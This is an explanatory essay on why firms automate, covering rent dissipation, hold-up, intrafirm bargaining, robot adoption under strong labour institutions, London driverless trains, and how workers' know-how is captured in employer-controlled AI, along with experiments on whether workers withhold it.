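Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cheaper production raised total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by 3% over the 36 years. They estimate that moving workers out of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving between 0.3% and 1.3%. Actual productivity rose by roughly a third over the same period, so on their account nearly all of the growth came from other technologies, such as tools that help people do tasks they already had.

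The range of 60% to 90% comes from assuming that the lost jobs paid either 20% or 35% above average. If the premium was 50%, automation reduced productivity. The calculation also depends on how much money the machines saved, which nobody has measured for most technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo took a figure of 30% from earlier research on industrial robots and applied it to all automation. If the true saving was half as large, the gain would roughly halve and the losses would outweigh it. If the saving was larger, the losses would offset a smaller share of the gain. The evidence that firms automated high-rent jobs does not depend on the 30% figure, so it is more reliable than the claim that automation added almost nothing to productivity.

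### A lower wage bill or a wish for control

Acemoglu and Restrepo write that in their framework automation is "partially motivated by a desire to dissipate rents", meaning wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. To support this, they found that industries with higher rents automated more between 1987 and 2016, even within manufacturing. Dizikes's MIT News article made a stronger claim in its headline, "Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages".

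But this "desire" is only a wish for a smaller wage bill, since the machine at $24 saves the firm $3 whether the extra $7 is a rent, compensation for danger or payment for rare talent. An employer who wanted control for its own sake might buy the machine even at $28, but the model does not allow for this. The results show that a firm can gain from automation that adds nothing to output, as the strong form of the claim about motive requires. In the model, though, the firm automates to save on wages, not to depend less on anyone.

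Too much automation does not prove that firms were after rents, either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, also concludes that firms can automate too much, but for a different reason. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales across the sector, and each firm takes account of only part of this loss when it automates. The more competitors a firm has, the more it automates beyond the level that would be best for all of them.

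Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*, which assumes a competitive economy without rents. They find that further automation should raise wages in all twelve of the industrialised countries they studied. They also attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share of income going to labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo agree that automation raises average wages when labour markets are competitive. The two pairs of economists disagree mainly about whether American labour markets are competitive enough for that result to hold, so the evidence for rents is important.

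### Scarce skill and generative AI

An anaesthetist may earn $150 an hour at any hospital in the country because few people can do the work. None of that is rent, meaning pay above what she could earn elsewhere, so replacing her with a machine that costs $120 an hour would save real resources. Yet a hospital with only one anaesthetist depends on her far more than a factory depends on a welder who earns a union premium. The model applies mainly to workers whose extra pay comes from where they work, and much less to experts whose skill would be valuable anywhere.

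Professional pay often combines a reward for skill with a rent. A medical licence certifies a skill that takes years to learn, but it also limits the number of competitors, and the extra pay that results from this limit is a rent. Doctors receive both in a single salary, so any estimate of how much AI would cut professionals' rents would have to separate them.

The data can't settle whether generative AI will reduce the rents of skilled staff, because the period ended before it was available and the workers who lost most had no degree. The exposure measure also counts only routine tasks, whereas generative AI can draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis. Acemoglu and Restrepo report a similar rate of lost rents among graduates, about 38%, but the standard error is 34 points, so the true figure could be zero. Their results also suggest that the effect was strongest early on, since 60% to 80%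 of the loss of rents, depending on the measure, occurred in the 1980s. They think firms may have automated the highest-rent jobs first, though they call the evidence suggestive.

Whether automation is wasteful also depends on the price of AI. If software could do the $27 job for $2 an hour and the worker found another job at $20, the firm would save $25 an hour, she would lose $7, and society would gain $18. Very cheap AI would therefore weaken the argument that firms automate wastefully, but she would still lose $7. If AI took over many jobs at once, she might not find another at $20.

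### When the employer doesn't know what workers prefer

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, any advantage that workers have over their employer makes a machine more attractive, but workers' private information can have the opposite effect. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2025) studies a firm that knows how well its workers do each of two tasks but not which task they prefer. It can't just ask them, because they would give whatever answer got them an easier load. The firm also has to keep each worker's load below the level at which they would burn out or leave.

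In a simplified example, two doctors, Anna and Ben, each see ten patients and write ten discharge letters a day, and neither will accept a more tiring workload. Anna finds a letter as tiring as two patients, so her day is as tiring as seeing 30 patients. Ben finds a letter half as tiring as a patient, so his day is as tiring as seeing 15. The hospital doesn't know which doctor finds letters more tiring.

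If a machine writes all the letters, the hospital can only ask the doctors to see more patients. Anna would put up with 30, but she has no reason to admit it, so the hospital can ask for only 15 each, or 30 in all. If the hospital leaves some letters to the doctors, it can offer them a choice between the usual load and 30 patients with no letters. Anna takes the 30 patients and Ben keeps the usual load. Together they see 40 patients and still write ten letters. The hospital gets more done by leaving some letters to the doctors, even if the machine writes them more cheaply, because it can then offer to relieve doctors of letters if they see more patients.

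This works only when tastes differ a lot. If Anna found a letter as tiring as 1.2 patients and Ben found it as tiring as one, the hospital could automate the letters and have each of them see 20 patients, or 40 in all, whereas the choice would bring only 32. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that if workers' relative dislike of one task is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the tasks are substitutes only if the highest is no more than twice the lowest. Automating one task then makes the other cheaper to staff and reduces what the firm gains from every group of workers, much as in models without private information. When the highest value is more than twice the lowest, some increases in automation make the other task more expensive to staff and raise what the firm gains from every group. A firm free to choose how much to automate would stop before those increases and leave its staff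 a more even mix of tasks.

In both models, workers can have an advantage that costs their employer money. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this advantage as a fixed addition to pay, which a machine removes. Valenzuela-Stookey treats it as a lighter workload, and its size depends on the choices the firm offers. In the example, automating the letters increases Anna's advantage, since she sees 15 patients when she would have accepted 30.

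Valenzuela-Stookey offers a theory without data, so the paper doesn't show how often firms hold back from automating for this reason. Wages are fixed in the basic version, though they can adjust in an extension where several firms compete for workers. The model also assumes that the firm knows how productive workers are but not what they like doing, so it doesn't cover the workers Taylor worried about, who found faster methods and kept them to themselves.

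## Automation as a bargaining move

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms take wages as given and then choose their machines. Many employers instead pay for equipment and training first, then negotiate with the people who have learned to use it. An employer who expects a hard negotiation has a reason to buy equipment that makes any one worker's departure less costly, even if that equipment produces less.

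### Hold-up

Hold-up, the demand for better terms once the other side has invested, can prevent an investment that would have paid for itself. Suppose a manufacturer is considering a $100 press that one worker could use to make goods worth $150. The worker has no other job available, and she and the firm will split equally whatever they would lose if they failed to agree.

If the firm could resell the press for the full $100, failing to agree would lose them only $50. The worker would get $25 and the firm would make a $25 profit. But if nobody else could use the press, the whole $150 would depend on an agreement. The worker would get $75, and the firm's $75 wouldn't cover the $100 it paid for the press. A firm that foresees this won't buy the press, so both miss out on the gains from using it.

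Economists call money that a firm can't get back a sunk cost, and the problem grows with the sunk part of the investment. The example follows the wage rule in Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2022), which also lets the firm choose a robot that does the whole job. If a robot could make the same goods for $130, the firm would buy it and earn $20. The press and the worker would have cost $30 less, but the worker could ask for more money once the press was in place.

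Hold-up gives an employer a reason to prefer equipment that replaces workers over equipment that needs them. A long contract would remove the problem if the worker could commit to a wage before the firm bought the equipment, but employees can usually quit.

### Pay that anyone can reopen

When one of a firm's workers leaves, the others may also become more valuable and ask for more pay. The economists Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel built a model around this problem, first in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993) and then in the published article *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining* (1996). They had in mind people who negotiate for themselves, either because the firm is small or because they matter a great deal to it, as managers, division heads and key engineers do.

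Suppose a workshop has two equally able workers, each of whom could earn $10 elsewhere. The owner must choose between equipment A and equipment B, which cost the same. With A, the workshop produces nothing without workers, $20 worth of goods with one worker and $100 worth with two. With B, it produces $40 worth without workers, $65 worth with one and $90 worth with two.

In the model, everyone knows these figures. Until work starts, either worker can reopen pay talks or leave. The owner can dismiss either of them but can't hire anyone new, perhaps because training takes too long. In each negotiation, the two sides split the gain from agreement equally.

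The calculation of the wage under A starts with the case where only one worker is left. She and the owner would produce $20, and she would give up $10 elsewhere, so they would gain $10 by agreeing. She would get her $10 plus half of that gain, or $15, and the owner would keep $5.

Now suppose both workers are there, each earning a wage of w. If one leaves, the owner makes only $5 with the other. Keeping him is therefore worth (100 − 2w) − 5 to her, and staying is worth w − 10 to him. Setting the two equal gives 95 − 2w = w − 10, so w is $35. The owner pays $70 in wages and makes $30.

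Under B, the first worker raises output from $40 to $65 and gives up $10, so agreement creates a gain of $15. Splitting it equally gives her $17.50 and leaves the owner $47.50. With two workers, the wage w gives the owner and the second worker equal gains from agreeing, so (90 − 2w) − 47.5 = w − 10, and w is again $17.50. The owner pays $35 in wages and keeps $55.

Stole and Zwiebel found a shortcut that works for any number of workers. If F(i) is output with i workers and w is now the outside wage, then:

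profit with n workers = [F(0) + (F(1) − w) + (F(2) − 2w) + … + (F(n) − nw)] ÷ (n + 1)

In words, profit is the average, over every staffing level from nobody to n, of output minus outside wages.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with 0, 1 and 2 workers | 0, 20, 100 | 40, 65, 90 |
| Output minus outside wages | 0, 10, 80 | 40, 55, 70 |
| Profit (the average of those three) | 30 | 55 |
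| Left for the two workers | 70 | 35 |
| Wage for each | 35 | 17.50 |

An owner who could hire at the outside wage would look only at the last staffing level and choose A, which would earn her $80, compared with $70 from B. An owner who has to bargain also cares how the workshop would do with fewer people, because that determines how much each worker can demand. She chooses B, which produces $10 less than A but raises her profit by $25 and costs the workers $35. She would still choose B if it cost up to $25 more than A.

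Stole and Zwiebel call a technology like B "frontloaded" because more of its output comes from the first few workers and less from the last. General Electric's record-playback system was somewhat frontloaded, since the firm could run a finished tape without the machinist who had made it.

The workers would gain from a promise to accept $20 each, since the owner would make $60 with A and they would earn more than they do with B. But once A was in the workshop, either worker could reopen the talks and hold out for $35, so the owner has no reason to believe the promise. The waste here arises because anyone can renegotiate the wage at any time, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model it arises because the wage is fixed. If each worker could pay the owner $25 for the job in advance, she would choose A and the waste would disappear. Stole and Zwiebel assume that workers can't afford such a payment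 or that the firm can't commit to providing the jobs and equipment it promises.

### Spare staff, unions and replacements

Hiring extra people, like buying machines, can make each worker less important. An owner who already has A could hire three more people who add nothing to output but could step in if somebody left. By the same formula, wages would fall to $11 and profit would rise from $30 to $45. In the full model, firms keep hiring until pay is down to about the outside wage, so bargaining power leads to too many jobs. The extra people are useful mainly for keeping wages down, and Stole and Zwiebel argue that a firm facing a new competitor needs fewer of them and so cuts more jobs than an ordinary firm would.

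In the model, the firm buys too much equipment only where it makes an extra worker less valuable. Where equipment makes an extra worker more valuable, the firm buys too little, because workers capture part of the return. Cahuc, Marque and Wasmer (2008) similarly concluded in *A Theory of Wages and Labour Demand with Intrafirm Bargaining* that firms may invest too much when the workers whom capital can replace have strong bargaining power.

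Firms have less reason to overhire as a way of holding down wages when machines and people can easily swap tasks. In *Endogenous Task Allocation and Intrafirm Bargaining*, Marczak and Beissinger (2025) model a firm that has a fixed amount of equipment and hands tasks back to people as it hires. Each new recruit still adds less output than the one before, but the drop is smaller than it would be if the division of tasks were fixed, so hiring does less to lower everyone's wage.

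An owner can also strengthen their bargaining position by reorganising the work. Suppose a firm produces nothing without its two specialists, who have no other offers. If each can produce $50 without the other and they produce $100 together, the firm makes $50. If they depend on each other, so that each produces $30 without the other and they produce $110 together, the firm makes only about $46.70, because either one can threaten to leave and take away the benefit of working together. An employer may therefore prefer to organise work so that one expert's absence doesn't hold up another, even if the firm produces less.

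The owner with technology A would be better off with a union. Each worker bargaining separately can threaten her with the loss of $80 of output. A union can make only one joint threat, and splitting the $80 gain from agreement would give her $40 and each worker $30. So a union can lower pay where each worker is hard to do without. Under B, where each worker adds the same amount, a union makes no difference. This applies to experts who can bargain effectively alone, which most employees can't.

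The ban on bringing in anyone new is a strong assumption. If the owner could immediately hire a $10 replacement for any worker who left, nobody could demand more than $10. She would make $80 with A and have no reason to choose B. *Involuntary Unemployment and Intrafirm Bargaining with Replacement Workers* (2000), by Catherine de Fontenay and Joshua Gans, analyzes bargaining when firms can use replacements. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original article, printed a comment by de Fontenay and Gans and a reply by Stole and Zwiebel in 2003. The assumption fits a worker with common skills much less well than an engineer who has spent years learning one firm's systems, so this motive for automating should be strongest where skill is hardest to replace.

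In *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019) solved the sequence of negotiations that Stole and Zwiebel had described and found that the wages and profits didn't match the formula. Workers who bargained earlier got more than those who bargained later, and more than the firm. An earlier version of the paper proposed another procedure, the "Rolodex game", that does produce the formula's results under mild conditions. The numbers in the example are therefore right for some ways of negotiating and not for others. Stole and Zwiebel's broader point doesn't depend on an equal split, because as long as workers get some share of the gain, it matters to the firm how it would manage without some of them.

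### A machine the firm never buys

An employer may benefit from a machine without installing it. Suppose a specialist helps a firm produce $100, could earn $10 elsewhere, and has no substitute. Together they make $90 more than they would apart. If they split that gain equally, she earns $55 and the firm makes $45. Then a supplier offers software that could do her job for $70, so the firm could make $30 without her. The gain from working together falls to $60, her wage falls to $40, and the firm makes $60.

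The firm doesn't buy the software, because it makes twice as much by keeping the specialist at the lower wage. But it would pay up to $15 for a trial or a supplier contract that gave it the option, even if it never used the software. This spending would fit the strong form of the claim about motive, since it adds nothing to output and benefits the firm only by weakening the specialist's negotiating position. Staff who see this coming may bargain over the work records that such software could learn from.

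The threat depends on a risk that the talks will break down. Stole and Zwiebel justify an equal split of the gain by assuming that every refused offer carries a small risk of ending the talks, which makes the firm's fallback matter. Without that risk, the specialist could point out that the firm was already making $45 with her and wouldn't walk away to make $30. The threat also depends on the software being ready. If it takes two years to install, the firm would have to get through those two years without her.

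The law professor Cynthia Estlund (2023) argues more broadly that American workers have lost power partly because employers have found more ways to replace them, including automation and outside contractors. The best available measurements concern human replacements. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (1995) covers more than 300 major American strikes in the 1980s and estimates the risk that the employer would hire replacements. That risk was lower when labour was scarce and when the workers had more experience, and unions were less likely to strike when the risk was high. Experience protected workers because it made them harder to replace, and software that captures the know-how of experienced staff could weaken that protection.

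If an employer's threat to automate succeeds, the worker stays, her pay falls and the employer doesn't buy a machine, so adoption figures don't record the effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model also leaves the effect out, because the model fixes the gap between a worker's pay and the value of her alternatives.

### Robots and labour-friendly countries

If employers buy robots to escape hold-up, they should buy the most where workers have strong rights and where the firm has sunk a lot of money before bargaining begins. Presidente tested this with data on industrial robots. Robot use varies widely between countries, even within one industry. Carmakers had 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in France, Belgium, Japan and South Korea. Robot prices vary too little between countries to explain these gaps.

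His main sample covers 35 OECD countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015. He used four measures of how far a country's institutions favour workers: constitutional protection of labour rights, the strength of employee representation, the share of workers in unions and the share covered by collective agreements. He measured sunk costs by the share of equipment each American industry bought second-hand in 1994, reasoning that if firms buy little second-hand equipment, the resale market is probably small and they would struggle to get their money back. By that measure, sunk costs are highest in cars and chemicals and lowest in construction, which uses general-purpose machines.

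Presidente then asked whether the gap in robot purchases between industries with high and low sunk costs was wider in labour-friendly countries. His method controls for anything that affects every industry in a country in a given year, such as unemployment benefits or a recession, and anything that affects an industry everywhere, such as better machine vision. He dropped the United States from the estimates because he had used its data to measure sunk costs.

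On three of the four measures, labour-friendly institutions were associated with about 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers each year in industries whose sunk costs were one standard deviation above average. That is large compared with the average across the whole dataset, about 0.47 a year. But two of the three results pass only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, and the fourth measure, union membership, showed no link. Collective agreements often cover people who don't belong to a union, which may be why membership is a poor guide to workers' power.

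The results for other equipment fit the theory better than the idea that rich countries simply buy more machinery. Most equipment needs people to run it, so hold-up should discourage firms from buying it. In industries with high sunk costs, Presidente found that overall investment per worker was about 26% lower in countries whose constitutions protected labour rights. Where many car workers belong to unions, the car industry tends to have many robots but relatively little capital per worker overall. In a separate test with broader industry groups, firms adopted more robots between 1995 and 2013 in the countries and industries with more industrial action before 1995.

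In his account, firms that use robots avoid the hold-up problem partly because robots aren't much of a sunk cost. A firm can reprogram a robot arm for another job, sell it second-hand or rent one rather than buy it. An AI system trained on one company's records may be harder to resell, and the company may then depend on its supplier instead of its staff.

Presidente also compared 53 richer and poorer countries directly. Those with strong employee representation used about twice the average number of robots per worker, and differences in labour institutions accounted for up to 34% of the variation in robot adoption. This comparison is weaker evidence, because countries that protect workers also differ in many other ways.

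Even the more careful comparison can't establish why managers bought robots. Strong institutions may raise wages most in industries with high sunk costs, which would give firms there the most reason to automate simply to cut their wage bills. Presidente accepts that his industry-level data can't rule out other explanations and don't necessarily show cause and effect. The robots in his data also replace mainly production workers. He expects engineers and other highly skilled staff to work alongside the robots and to have fewer conflicts with management, so the results provide little evidence on whether employers automate to depend less on professionals.

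### When workers' representatives help

Strong representation might also lead to more robots by making it easier for employers and staff to agree on automation. Staff who fear for their jobs can withhold what they know or refuse to cooperate with a new machine. Representatives who can hold managers to a promise of retraining or no dismissals may persuade staff to accept the machine. In that case, good relations with workers lead the employer to automate more.

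Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied individual workplaces in *Robots and Worker Voice* and later papers. According to Presidente, they found that workplaces with stronger employee representation used more automation, as he did for countries. But the link was stronger where workers and managers cooperated more, and it should have been weaker there if employers were mainly escaping conflict. Their evidence also has limits, since it comes either from firms in several countries at one point in time or from Italian firms followed over several years, and firms with good labour relations may simply be better run.

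Research on Germany also fits the cooperative explanation better. Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots displaced fewer workers in areas where more people belonged to unions. Presidente concedes that this is hard to reconcile with his argument, but thinks Germany may be an exception because of its unusual relations between workers and employers. His own finding about strikes supports his argument. Both explanations could be true in different places, and counting robots doesn't show whether employers bought them to get round their staff or with their staff's consent.

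### Driverless trains in London

In July 2020, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, openly linked driverless trains on the London Underground to the power of the unions. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, had lost much of its income in the pandemic and needed government money. Johnson said driverless trains should be a condition of its next funding deal. "Let's not be the prisoners of the unions any more," he told reporters, according to the BBC's *Boris Johnson: TfL driverless trains 'should be funding condition'* (2020). He also said the technology would give passengers a better service and help the economy. He had fought bitter disputes with the Underground unions as mayor of London from 2008 to 2016.

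Many Tube trains accelerate and brake by themselves, but Railnews (2020) reported that a driver in the cab still controls the doors, starts the train at each station and can take over. On the Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers since 1987, a member of staff on board does these jobs.

TfL's own estimate came out that October, after the drivers' union Aslef obtained an internal document from a review of TfL's finances that the government had demanded. The BBC's *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study* reported that converting the whole network would cost £7 billion and be "poor value for money". Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* put the net cost at £5.6 billion after extra revenue and lower running costs, and reported that no line would recover its costs over the life of the equipment. TfL expected some benefits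 to passengers, including better safety and accessibility. It also judged that self-driving trains with a driver or attendant in charge of the doors would be reasonable value as part of a wider line upgrade.

Aslef had an interest in publishing the document, and TfL was in a dispute with the government. But the figures are detailed, and TfL told the BBC that it wasn't actively pursuing driverless trains. Leaving aside the benefits to passengers, the plan would have been justified only if independence from the drivers was worth at least £5.6 billion.

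The plan probably would not have achieved that independence. AOL's *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7 billion, claims leaked document* (2020) reported that every train would still need an operator on board, and that higher maintenance costs would cancel out the savings on staff. The unions could therefore have organised the operators. An earlier newspaper leader column, quoted in The Guardian's *'Driverless' tube trains* (2012), argued however that any qualified member of staff could take charge of an automatic train, "diminishing the disruption caused by strikes". The Guardian's writer asked how many other staff would be trained and willing to stand in for strikers.

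Johnson's remark shows that a powerful politician wanted automation partly to weaken a union. But he didn't run the Tube, and the organisation that did had worked out the costs and advised against automation. The government's 2022 funding settlement still required the mayor to continue work on driverless trains, according to Parallel Parliament (2022). On 26 November 2026, Tube drivers in the RMT union began a 24-hour strike over plans for a voluntary four-day week, and Xinhua's *Tube drivers in London begin 24-hour strike* (2026) reported that services on the Central line had stopped.

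## Turning workers' know-how into the employer's AI

An employer who threatens to replace skilled staff needs something that can do their work. Robots and self-driving trains come from outside suppliers, and even record-playback needed a machinist to cut a part for the recording. AI can draw on records that work leaves behind anyway, such as emails, calls, corrections and screen activity, so staff may help to build their own replacement without being asked.

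Ekelhart and colleagues call this expertise capture, meaning that workers' knowledge and judgement are absorbed into AI resources that the employer or platform controls. They use the term where a worker contributes some judgement, a system keeps it, and the organisation still controls that system after she stops taking part. An employer can do this without training a model or wanting to weaken anyone, so an example of expertise capture doesn't establish what the employer wanted.

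### One correction, step by step

In the paper's running example, an AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and a support agent replaces it with one that offers an approved hardship exception. For instance, the customer may have lost his job and want more time to pay a bill. The agent knows that the company allows this and that the customer would probably leave if refused.

The company's system logs the assistant's draft, the agent's version and her name. A quality team reviews the exchange and saves it as a model answer. Software then turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer find texts with similar meanings. When another customer writes about losing his job, the assistant retrieves the answer and follows it. The whole support team can then use the agent's judgement without anyone having trained a model.

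Engineers can also pair the two replies, marking the assistant's as worse and the agent's as better. They use many such pairs to train an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves without rewriting the model. Later they build the adapter into the company's next assistant, or train the new assistant on the old one's answers.

| What the correction has become | Can the company trace it to the agent? | Can the company withdraw it? |
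|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Yes, if the log records who wrote it | Yes, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Stored example | Usually, if it links back to the log | Yes, but less cleanly once software has merged it into a summary |
| Training pair | Usually, if it links back to the log | Yes, until training starts |
| Part of an adapter | Only roughly, from training records | Only by deleting the whole adapter or retraining without her |
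| Part of a later assistant | Hardly, unless someone recorded every step | Deleting the original may change nothing |

Once a company has trained a model on a worker's correction, it can no longer reliably withdraw that correction. Before training, the correction is a stored record that somebody can find and delete. Training spreads its effect over many numbers in the model, which other people's corrections have also changed. Researchers can estimate only roughly how much one example influenced a model. Their "unlearning" methods try to remove an example's influence, but these can damage the model's other abilities, and it is hard to check that they have worked. Retraining the model without the example is more thorough, but it is expensive and requires a clean copy of all the other data.

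The company may lose track of the correction much earlier than that if its log doesn't record names or its software blends several agents' answers into one summary. Rules about the original record also don't cover anything derived from it. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that deleting logs after ninety days does nothing about a model trained on them in the second week.

If the agent resigns, she keeps her skill but loses the prompts, examples and stored memory she used to apply it. The company keeps the assistant she helped improve. Engineers already use every technique in this sequence, but Ekelhart and colleagues built the example to explain their framework and didn't follow a correction through a real company. They also don't estimate how many employers get as far as training.

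### The experts who taught the assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity, measured by problems resolved per hour, by 15% on average. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

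Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, explain how such assistants come to copy the best agents: AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, and the transcripts can carry labels showing which text a top performer produced. (Danielle Li worked on both papers.)

Suppose an expert resolves three problems an hour and a novice two. If the expert leaves and a novice takes her place, the company loses one problem an hour. If an AI assistant raises the novice to 2.6 and leaves the expert at three, the company loses only 0.4. The expert could still take her skill to a competitor, but her employer has less reason to pay extra to keep her.

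The study doesn't support the strong claim that employers buy AI assistants in order to depend less on skilled staff, because a 15% rise in output is reason enough to buy one. It does show that an assistant that succeeds in raising output can also make experts easier to replace.

Customer support is unusual in having recorded its staff for decades, but other employers are catching up. In a 2024 OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 55% monitored the content of their communications. Three-quarters collected data on workers, and nine in ten of those didn't let workers opt out. Professionals' written records can also train AI. Researchers trained NYUTron, a medical language model, on ten years of notes by doctors and nurses at the hospital system NYU Langone. Doctors may not know that their notes will be used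 this way.

### Why workers would hold back

If workers do find out, they have a reason to reveal less. Cullen and colleagues model a firm and several workers over two periods. In each period the firm agrees a wage with each worker separately, and the worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use. Her output depends on how much she uses, and whatever she reveals in the first period trains an AI system for the second.

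The firm can't write a contract demanding particular knowledge, because it doesn't know what she knows. Nor can the two sides fix the second wage in advance. By then the AI system has improved the firm's outside option, since it can produce something even if her position stays empty. Her second wage is:

wage = her bargaining share × (her output − the AI system's output without her)

The wage can't fall below zero. Workers in the model have no other job offers.

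Suppose three equally good agents each produce $100 per period, and the firm splits the gain from any agreement equally with them. Without recording, each agent earns $50 per period and the firm keeps $50. Now suppose the firm records them and can build an assistant that produces 60% of what its best recorded agent produced. If the agents work as usual, the assistant could earn the firm $60 per period in an empty position. Keeping an agent then adds only $40, so her wage falls to $20.

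The firm doesn't use the assistant, because an agent still produces more than the assistant would. Output is unchanged, and the firm makes $30 more from each agent only because it could now manage without her better than before. The assistant has the same effect as software that an employer obtains as a threat and never installs, except that its know-how came from the agents.

If the agents instead expect this, each could hide half of what she knows, for example by leaving steps undocumented or discussing difficult cases outside the company's systems. Doing so costs her $5 in extra effort. If all three do it, each produces only $50 in the first period. The assistant could then produce $30, so the second wage is $35, not $20.

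But the firm expects less from the agents in the first period and pays each only $27.50, which leaves her $22.50 after her extra effort. Over both periods she gets $57.50, compared with $70 if nobody had hidden anything. The firm makes $87.50 from each agent, less than the $100 it would have made without recording them. It would gain from promising not to train AI on their work, if they believed the promise.

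No agent gains by being the only one to stop hiding. If she did, the assistant would improve to $60, and she would lose $15 in wages to save $5 of effort. But if the other two had already revealed everything, hiding would cost her $5 and gain her nothing. So either outcome can last, with all three hiding or all three revealing everything. In Cullen and colleagues' general model, too, a worker gains less by keeping quiet the more her colleagues have already taught the system.

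### Who should own the records

One remedy is to let each worker own the records of her work. If she and the firm can't agree in the second period, the firm must take her data out of the AI assistant. She then has no reason to hide what she knows, since good records make her more valuable.

In the example, this doesn't help her. If any one agent withdraws her recordings, the assistant can still learn the same things from the other two, so it still produces $60 and her wage stays at $20. Even if she could claim the whole gain from an agreement, she would get only $40, compared with $100 for the same bargaining power without AI. Cullen and colleagues prove that when there are at least three equally skilled workers whose records are perfect substitutes, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than no recording at all.

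Collective ownership works better because the agents withdraw together. If talks fail, the firm has no agents and no recordings, so it produces nothing in the second period. The three agents as a group therefore split the $300 evenly with the firm, and each agent earns $50, as she did without AI.

| Arrangement | Each agent's total over two periods | Firm's profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | $100 | $100 |
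| Firm owns the records, agents hide nothing | $70 | $130 |
| Firm owns the records, agents hide half | $57.50 | $87.50 |
| Each agent owns her own records | $70 | $130 |
| Agents own the records together | $100 | $100 |

The difference is larger if the assistant is better than the agents. If it makes every position worth $120, individual owners earn nothing in the second period, because none of them can make the assistant worse by withdrawing. Agents who bargain together earn $60 each, and the firm also makes $60 from each position, so both do better than without AI.

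In Stole and Zwiebel's example, a union instead lowered pay, because each worker alone could threaten the owner with a large loss. Recordings remove that individual threat, so only a joint refusal still hurts the firm.

The argument for collective ownership rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that workers' records are substitutes for one another. A specialist whose records contain something nobody else knows is in a much stronger position, and the firm may pay her well in the first period to get it. The second is that the union has no internal disputes. The best workers' records may be worth far more than the others', and those workers may object to equal shares.

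Workers who jointly refuse to share their know-how have power only if the firm can't get an equally good AI assistant without them. A supplier might sell the firm one trained on the work of another company's staff. Cullen and colleagues expect firms to keep needing examples from their own workplaces, even if AI becomes much better at general reasoning. If that expectation is wrong, owning the records of workers' know-how will be worth little to anyone.

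### Do workers hold back in practice?

Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers respond in this way with an online experiment. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. The others watched a similar video that also explained that employers can use records of people's work to train AI to copy their skills.

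Many respondents believed they had knowledge they could withhold from their employer. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had expertise that their company's documents and training materials didn't contain.

| Share unwilling to do it for their employer | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
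| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share personal AI prompts about work | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Share unofficial messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |

Across the five answers combined, the explanation raised the share who were unwilling from 12.8% to 17.2%. That is a noticeable effect for a two-minute video, but more than four in five people still did not refuse. The difference for recorded demonstrations and the small rise in the share who said they would work more slowly under surveillance could both easily be due to chance.

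Saying that one would withhold something is also easier than doing it. Cullen and colleagues therefore asked respondents about their work on Prolific itself, where AI may replace people who answer surveys for money. Of those who had heard the explanation, 92% let the researchers use their answers to develop AI, compared with 95% of the others. For a 100-minute survey designed to train an AI version of themselves, the first group wanted about $63 and the second $49. When the researchers reminded people that somebody else might do it for less, the prices fell to about $42 and $37. Neither price gap between the groups was statistically significant. The lower prices after the reminder fit the argument that competition between workers weakens individual owners.

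A later version of the paper, from March 2026, put more money at stake and found a bigger effect. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. Among those who had learned that such data could train AI, 41% turned the money down, compared with 25% of the others. The informed participants were also less willing to do future surveys at their usual pay.

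This is better evidence than a stated intention because refusing cost people money. But a survey-taker who refuses a stranger loses a few dollars, while an employee who stops documenting her work may anger her manager. The sample in the 2025 draft was also unusual because 72% of respondents managed somebody and all respondents earned extra money from surveys.

Respondents preferred the right to sell their own work data, the remedy that does badly in the model. About two-thirds of those who had heard the explanation wanted this right (the draft gives both 64% and roughly 70%), while 46% wanted to decide jointly with colleagues and the same share wanted a ban on using work data to develop AI. For each policy, about seven in ten wouldn't accept any pay cut to get it.

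### Sharing with people and with AI

Workers might also refuse because they dislike giving away their knowledge to anyone. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* separates this reluctance from a reluctance to teach a machine. Its 61 participants worked full-time in human resources, marketing, sales or management, and each spent about an hour on a simulated task from their field. The managers, for example, had to rate an employee who had missed targets partly because of the managers' own staffing decisions.

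Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned their responses into a list of reusable knowledge, which they could correct. They then decided whether to put the material into a company repository. The researchers told a random half of them that human professionals would use the material and the other half that AI systems would.

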